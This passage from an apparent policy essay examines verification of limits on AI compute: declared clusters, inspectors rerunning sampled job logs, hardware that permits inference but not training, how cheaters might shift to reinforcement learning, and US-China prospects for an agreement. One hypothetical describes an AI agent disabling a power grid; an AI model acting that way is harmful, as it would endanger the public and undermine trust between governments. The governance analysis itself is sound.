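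This helps to explain why Plan S would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared facility. At the speed assumed above, 1,000 chips could carry out 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, but 16 would need about five years. Inspectors could therefore ignore very small clusters, though they would still have to monitor universities and small companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

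To show what its chips are doing, a company could keep a log of every job. Inspectors could rerun a random sample inside the data centre and compare the results, without taking any secrets away. If 1% of the entries were false and inspectors reran 300 jobs, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). This check would miss jobs left out of the log, so inspectors would also have to compare the total work logged with the amount the chips could have done.

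Kokotajlo encourages engineers to develop equipment that would let a data centre run models but not train them. One way is to slow the connections between groups of chips. In pretraining, thousands of chips constantly exchange data as they adjust the same weights, whereas a few chips can process a customer's question without exchanging data with the rest.

Reinforcement learning is harder to detect in this way because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks, which can look very similar to serving customers from outside. Larsen and Dean would therefore have companies record the purpose of each job and whether its output feeds back into training. If inspectors could detect secret pretraining more easily than secret reinforcement learning, an agreement would push cheaters towards reinforcement learning, the method that worries Kaplan.

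### A shrinking opportunity

*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. If so, a measure that a government could have enforced earlier might no longer work by the time it had better evidence.

Verification that covers 99% of the world's compute might be very reassuring at first, but better algorithms could make it much less so within two years. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10% of the world's compute today, and the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, it would take only 1.1% of today's compute. The 1% of compute that the AI Futures Project thinks countries couldn't easily declare would then be almost enough, even if the number of chips hadn't grown.

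Governments might also become more dependent on AI. Once armies, hospitals and tax offices use models that their suppliers update every few weeks, a rule slowing those updates would affect the officials who have to enforce it. Companies might gain more political influence as they grow.

Governments could also get better at restraining AI. Engineers may develop cheaper verification devices, and AI could help inspectors search millions of log entries. Voters may demand more control after they have seen AI do serious harm. The possibility that governments will lose the chance to restrain AI is therefore a better reason to start work on verification now than to rush into a permanent agreement. Devices take years to design and test, but governments can decide how strict the limits should be after they know whether the devices work.

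### Whether governments would agree

Talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2026 produced an agreement on a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on the pace of AI development. Amodei welcomed the channel and the encouragement of further cooperation. But China and the United States can warn each other about accidents and still develop AI as fast as they can.

Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, has suggested that it may take a crisis to bring about an agreement. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as reported in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The attack was also one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing a slowdown. It injured nobody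 and didn't lead to a treaty, but it changed what the heads of two leading companies were willing to say in public.

A worse crisis might have more effect, but not necessarily a good one. If an AI agent disabled a power grid and two governments suspected each other, the incident could destroy the trust they need for an agreement. Governments would also be writing rules under great pressure, and would be more likely to choose sensible ones if someone had already drafted the text and tested the verification, as Leicht recommends.

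The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if it happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse. A small chance of avoiding a disaster can be worth a lot of effort, but the low odds are a good reason to prefer first steps that would be useful even without the full agreement.

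Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that this reverses the order in Plan A, where international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. A domestic law could also impose limits that companies can't set together, because competition law generally prevents rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

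Kokotajlo answers the objection that China would overtake the United States by arguing that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Suppose China is six months behind and the United States cuts its pace in half. If none of China's progress depended on American progress, China would catch up in a year. If half of it did, China's pace would fall by a quarter and it would need two years. If all of it did, China would never catch up. Nobody knows the true share, and it could fall if Chinese developers responded by doing more research of their own.

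Domestic rules would also let Americans test the system before asking other countries to join. Larsen and Dean argue that companies could start disclosing their compute use voluntarily, which would help competitors trust a company that said it was slowing down and would make later regulation easier to write. If American companies had a year of audited records, US negotiators could show China how the system worked and what it had missed. China would still need a way to check the records itself, and the United States would need the same ability to check Chinese data centres.
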